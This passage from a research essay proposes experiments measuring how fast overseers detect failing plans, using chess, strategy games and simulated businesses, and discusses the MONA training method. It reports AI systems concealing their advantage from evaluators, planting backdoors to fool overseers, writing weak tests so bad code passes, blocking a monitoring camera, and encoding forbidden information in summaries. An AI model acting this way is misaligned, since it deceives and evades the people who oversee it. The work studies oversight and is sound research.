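The share of failures that are still recoverable also depends on the task. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a range from 7.6 percent for a coding agent to 87.4 percent in telecom customer support. Recoverability can improve again during a run, as it did in 8 of 20 robot runs that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues examined closely. Experimenters should therefore test recovery at several moves after the alarm instead of assuming that recovery gets harder with each one.

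### An opponent that tries to look harmless

In another set of games, the experimenters train the stronger side to win while keeping the evaluator's estimate high. They compare these games with ordinary ones in which the engine's scores fell at about the same rate, so that any extra delay in detection comes from the concealment and not from a difference in how fast the stronger side wins.

This matching matters because a more capable opponent may win more often without hiding any better. When Engels and colleagues had AI models plant backdoors in code, stronger models succeeded more often only because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the overseer than those of weaker models.

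The experimenters should tell half the evaluators that some opponents may be hiding their advantage. If these evaluators notice concealed losses sooner but also raise more alarms in ordinary games, telling them may only have made them more suspicious. The experimenters should also measure how many wins the stronger side gives up to look harmless. If it gives up many, watching for signs of its advantage is useful even when it hides those signs from the evaluator.

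### Training and AI help

One third of the evaluators work alone, one third receive training first, and one third get help from an AI assistant. The training could use a hundred practice games in which evaluators see the engine's estimates after giving their own. The test games should include kinds of positions that the training left out, because extra practice against one attack did little to protect KataGo from the next attack.

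The assistant has to be weaker than the stronger side, because an overseer with a trusted assistant stronger than the opponent could just read the assistant's estimate, as DeepMind's staff did during AlphaGo's games. A more realistic assistant might play the position out many times at the 1900 level, or compare how many acceptable moves each side has. The experimenters should also score the assistant's own alarms, to check whether the human evaluator improves on them.

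### When few plans are going wrong

A third of the games in this experiment are lost, but far fewer real plans may be failing. Suppose 2 percent of 1,000 plans are going wrong, and an overseer detects 80 percent of those but raises false alarms on 10 percent of the others:

- 20 plans are going wrong, and the overseer detects 16.
- 980 plans are fine, and the overseer raises false alarms on 98.
- Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or about 14 percent, are true.

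For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.6 percent. A second check of every alarm would also help. If it were as accurate as the first and made independent mistakes, it would confirm about 13 of the true alarms and 10 of the false ones, so about 57 percent of the confirmed alarms would be true. The gain would be much smaller if the two overseers tended to make the same mistakes.

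Checking one plan repeatedly makes false alarms more common. If each of 20 independent checks has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

If a plan has 20 independent checks, each can have a false-alarm rate of only about 0.26 percent to keep the chance of any false alarm during the plan at 5 percent. Successive checks on the same plan usually resemble each other, so if each has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 checks is between 5 and 64 percent. The experimenters can measure this chance directly by counting how many games contain a false alarm.

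Earlier warnings usually mean more false alarms. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) trained a monitor to predict failure from a robot-control model's activations. They estimated the point of no return by restoring saved states of the simulation and letting the robot continue.

| Alarm threshold | Successful runs with an alarm | Failures caught before the point of no return | Median lead time |
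|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

About half of the robot's runs failed. If only 2 percent failed, the strictest of these thresholds would give about 7 useful warnings and 137 false alarms per 1,000 runs.

Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. If 2 percent of plans fail and a monitor detects 80 percent of those failures, a 10 percent false-alarm rate is worthwhile only if catching a failure prevents more than about six times the harm a false alarm causes. A quick check of a plan that might destroy a company's data easily meets that condition. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' robots did not meet it, because a failed run wasted only time, while each alarm forced a disruptive reset. About 11 to 14 percent of the runs in their main tests failed, and even a detector that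 caught every failure would have been worthwhile only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0 to 3.3 percent of the successful runs. The real monitors did better on the usual measures of accuracy and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none was clearly better than never intervening.

### How many games?

Suppose evaluators working alone give a timely warning in 40 percent of lost games, and training raises this to 60 percent. Experimenters would need about 95 independent lost games per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a rise from 40 to 50 percent would take about 385 per group.

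Games judged by the same person aren't independent, because some people are simply better at this. If each evaluator judges 20 lost games and the correlation between their results is 0.1, the number of games needed is multiplied by:

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

Detecting the larger effect then requires about 275 lost games, or 14 evaluators, in each group. With four rating levels and three kinds of support, the study needs 168 evaluators. If each game takes ten minutes to judge, each evaluator needs about ten hours. Detecting the smaller effect at every level would require about 670 evaluators, so testing for it at a single Elo gap would be more sensible.

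The choice of games also adds uncertainty. If everyone sees the same 20 lost games, the result may depend on something unusual about those games. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had this problem because their hundreds of robot tasks were variations on only ten. Accounting for this widened the 95 percent range for one monitor's extra resets per completed task from 0.03–0.14 to 0.02–0.28. The chess experimenters should draw sets of games from a much larger collection and show each set to evaluators at all four rating levels.

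### Strategy games and simulated businesses

To repeat the experiment with long plans, researchers need tasks that have a clear result, can go wrong gradually, and can restart from a saved point. Strategy games come closest. In *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), language models played *Civilization VI*, in which players build an empire over as many as 300 turns and can win in six ways. A model sees most information only if it asks for it. The models were instructed to check every 20 turns how close each player was to winning, but they did so only every 30 to 75 turns. In 8 of 20 defeats that they could have seen coming, they never checked during the last 20 turns.

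This setup separates two causes of detection lag. An overseer may not have looked at the relevant information, or may have looked and not understood it. A reminder fixes only the first problem. The obstacle is expense, since each game took two to eight hours and cost $31 to $229 in model fees. Replaying one position 32 times could therefore cost up to about $1,000 for the cheapest game and $7,000 for the most expensive. Andrews and colleagues' 23 games, with three wins, were too few even to show which model was best.

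A simulated business clearly loses when it runs out of money. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), an AI agent runs a startup for 500 simulated days, and most leading models struggle to avoid bankruptcy. In He, Jain and colleagues' *YC-Bench* (2026), a startup runs for a year and early mistakes compound. Only 3 of the 12 models tested consistently finished with more than their starting $200,000. At the end of each simulated month, an overseer could estimate the company's chance of finishing above that amount. The experimenters could check the estimate by restarting the company from that point many times. The bank balance would be a simple baseline for comparison, since the overseer should be able to spot trouble before it shows in the balance.

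*FM-Bench* (2026) has agents manage an organisation against rivals. Every model lasted to the end, so an experimenter would have to define losing as falling behind the others. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) measures an online retailer's total assets after a simulated year. Over 8,647 repeat purchases from honest suppliers, 16 models showed no clear sign of negotiating better prices as the year went on. An overseer could notice this kind of steady loss just by comparing invoices.

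*CoffeeBench* (2026) offers a natural setting for the concealment games. Six agents run the farms, roasteries and shops in a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. The paper also tests whether agents inflate their figures when under pressure to meet performance targets. An experimenter could give one overseer the agent's own reports and another the company's real accounts, then compare how long each takes to notice that the business is failing.

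### Software projects and training runs

Software projects lasting several weeks are the hardest to test this way. *ProjDevBench* (2026) contains 20 complete projects, and its developers say adding more takes substantial effort because each needs a clear specification and reliable tests. *TheBotCompany* (2026) ran four longer projects without human guidance, but its developers judged that even one controlled comparison with a single agent over several days was not feasible. Restarting such a project dozens of times would be harder still. Shen and colleagues' coding runs averaged only about 61 steps, yet a quarter of those they tried to rebuild did not replay exactly.

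Testing warnings on recorded projects takes less work because the results are already known. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real AI training runs. They showed language models the first 20 percent of each run, with its settings and code, and asked them to forecast the rest. The best models predicted smooth runs slightly better than the best curve-fitting method, and seeing related runs cut their errors by 39 percent. But no method reliably identified in advance which runs would fail. Researchers can use records like these to measure false alarms and how early a warning comes, but not to find out whether acting on the warning would have helped.

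### Training an AI to take only steps that the overseer approves

Developers can try to prevent an AI system from learning plans that its overseer doesn't understand, instead of trying to detect bad plans. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that lead to the highest total reward, including rewards many steps later. It can therefore learn a harmless-looking first step that sets up a harmful later one. MONA trains the agent on each step's own reward only:

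reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps the overseer expects to be useful.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, earning reward for valid tests and for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better code, according to separate tests. In another experiment, an agent monitored by a camera had to push one box into a hole. It learned to block the camera and push in two boxes under ordinary training, but not under MONA.

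In these experiments, the overseer never had to notice the cheating. But MONA still requires the overseer to judge before each step whether it will help, which is the ability the chess experiment measures. If evaluators tend to overrate certain positions, MONA will reward steps that lead to them. The agent also still has an incentive to make a single step look better than it is.

Basing approval on what happens afterwards brings the original problem back. Farquhar and colleagues tried it with a model that summarised loan applications and then decided on them. They based approval for each summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model reached from it. The model learned to hint at the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, which the task was meant to prevent.

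Approval doesn't have to be perfect. In the camera experiment, the agent still learned the intended behaviour from quite noisy approval if the researchers let it look a few steps further ahead. But *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced perfect approval with a model that had learned to predict it. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent with perfect approval. Heath trained it for at most a few thousand steps, compared with about a million in the original, so more training might close much of the gap.

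MONA also gives up good plans that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues use AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol as an example. Experts first thought the move was a mistake, so an overseer at their level wouldn't have approved it. The chess experiment could measure how much this limits play by asking evaluators to rate several possible moves in each position and having a program always play the one they rate highest. The program's results would show how strong a player can become using only the evaluators' foresight.

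### Does chess resemble a real plan?

Real plans, unlike chess, have no fixed rules. A supplier can go bankrupt, a client can change the requirements, and a new law can make the plan pointless. This could make losses harder to notice than in chess. They could also be easier to notice, because a manager can ask questions, demand a progress report or stop work for a week. Detection lags measured in chess therefore shouldn't be applied directly to companies or software projects. Comparisons between methods are more likely to carry over. If training shortens the lag in chess, *Civilization VI* and a simulated business, it is reasonable to try it on real projects.

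The overseer of a real plan may also be unsure what the AI agent is aiming at. Experimenters can reproduce some of this uncertainty by mixing three kinds of games. In some, the second player tries to win in the ordinary way. In others, it conceals its attempt to win, and in the rest it secretly helps the first player. An overseer who treats every strange move as hostile will then raise false alarms about the helper.

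A more serious problem is that business plans have no reference evaluator like Stockfish in chess. *Business Arena* (2026) notes that real markets have no single correct course to compare an agent's decisions with. Simplifying the market makes decisions easier to judge but removes much of what makes business difficult.

A strong AI judge isn't a reliable substitute for the engine. Shen and colleagues had four leading models mark the first mistake in each failed coding run. At about two thirds of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success hadn't fallen. The two newest models also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. Restarting the agent where a judge had marked a mistake lowered its expected success rate.

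Repeated restarts are a better substitute, because they need only a saved state and a way to recognise success. When Shen and colleagues restarted runs at moments chosen using their own measurements, the expected success rate rose from 44 to 57 percent. But restarts measure one agent's chances under one time limit, and they work only for tasks that can be restarted. A company can't rerun a long plan from an earlier month, so researchers can only compare warnings with final results across many such plans. If 2 percent of the plans fail, collecting 95 failures takes about 4,750 plans.

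Overseers would also see failures less often than the chess evaluators do. An evaluator who has just watched 20 lost games knows what losing looks like and expects to see it again, but an overseer who sees one failing plan in 50 may stop looking carefully. The experimenters could test this by giving some evaluators a long series of games in which the weaker side almost never loses, and comparing their detection lag in the few lost games with that of evaluators who saw the same games in the usual mix.
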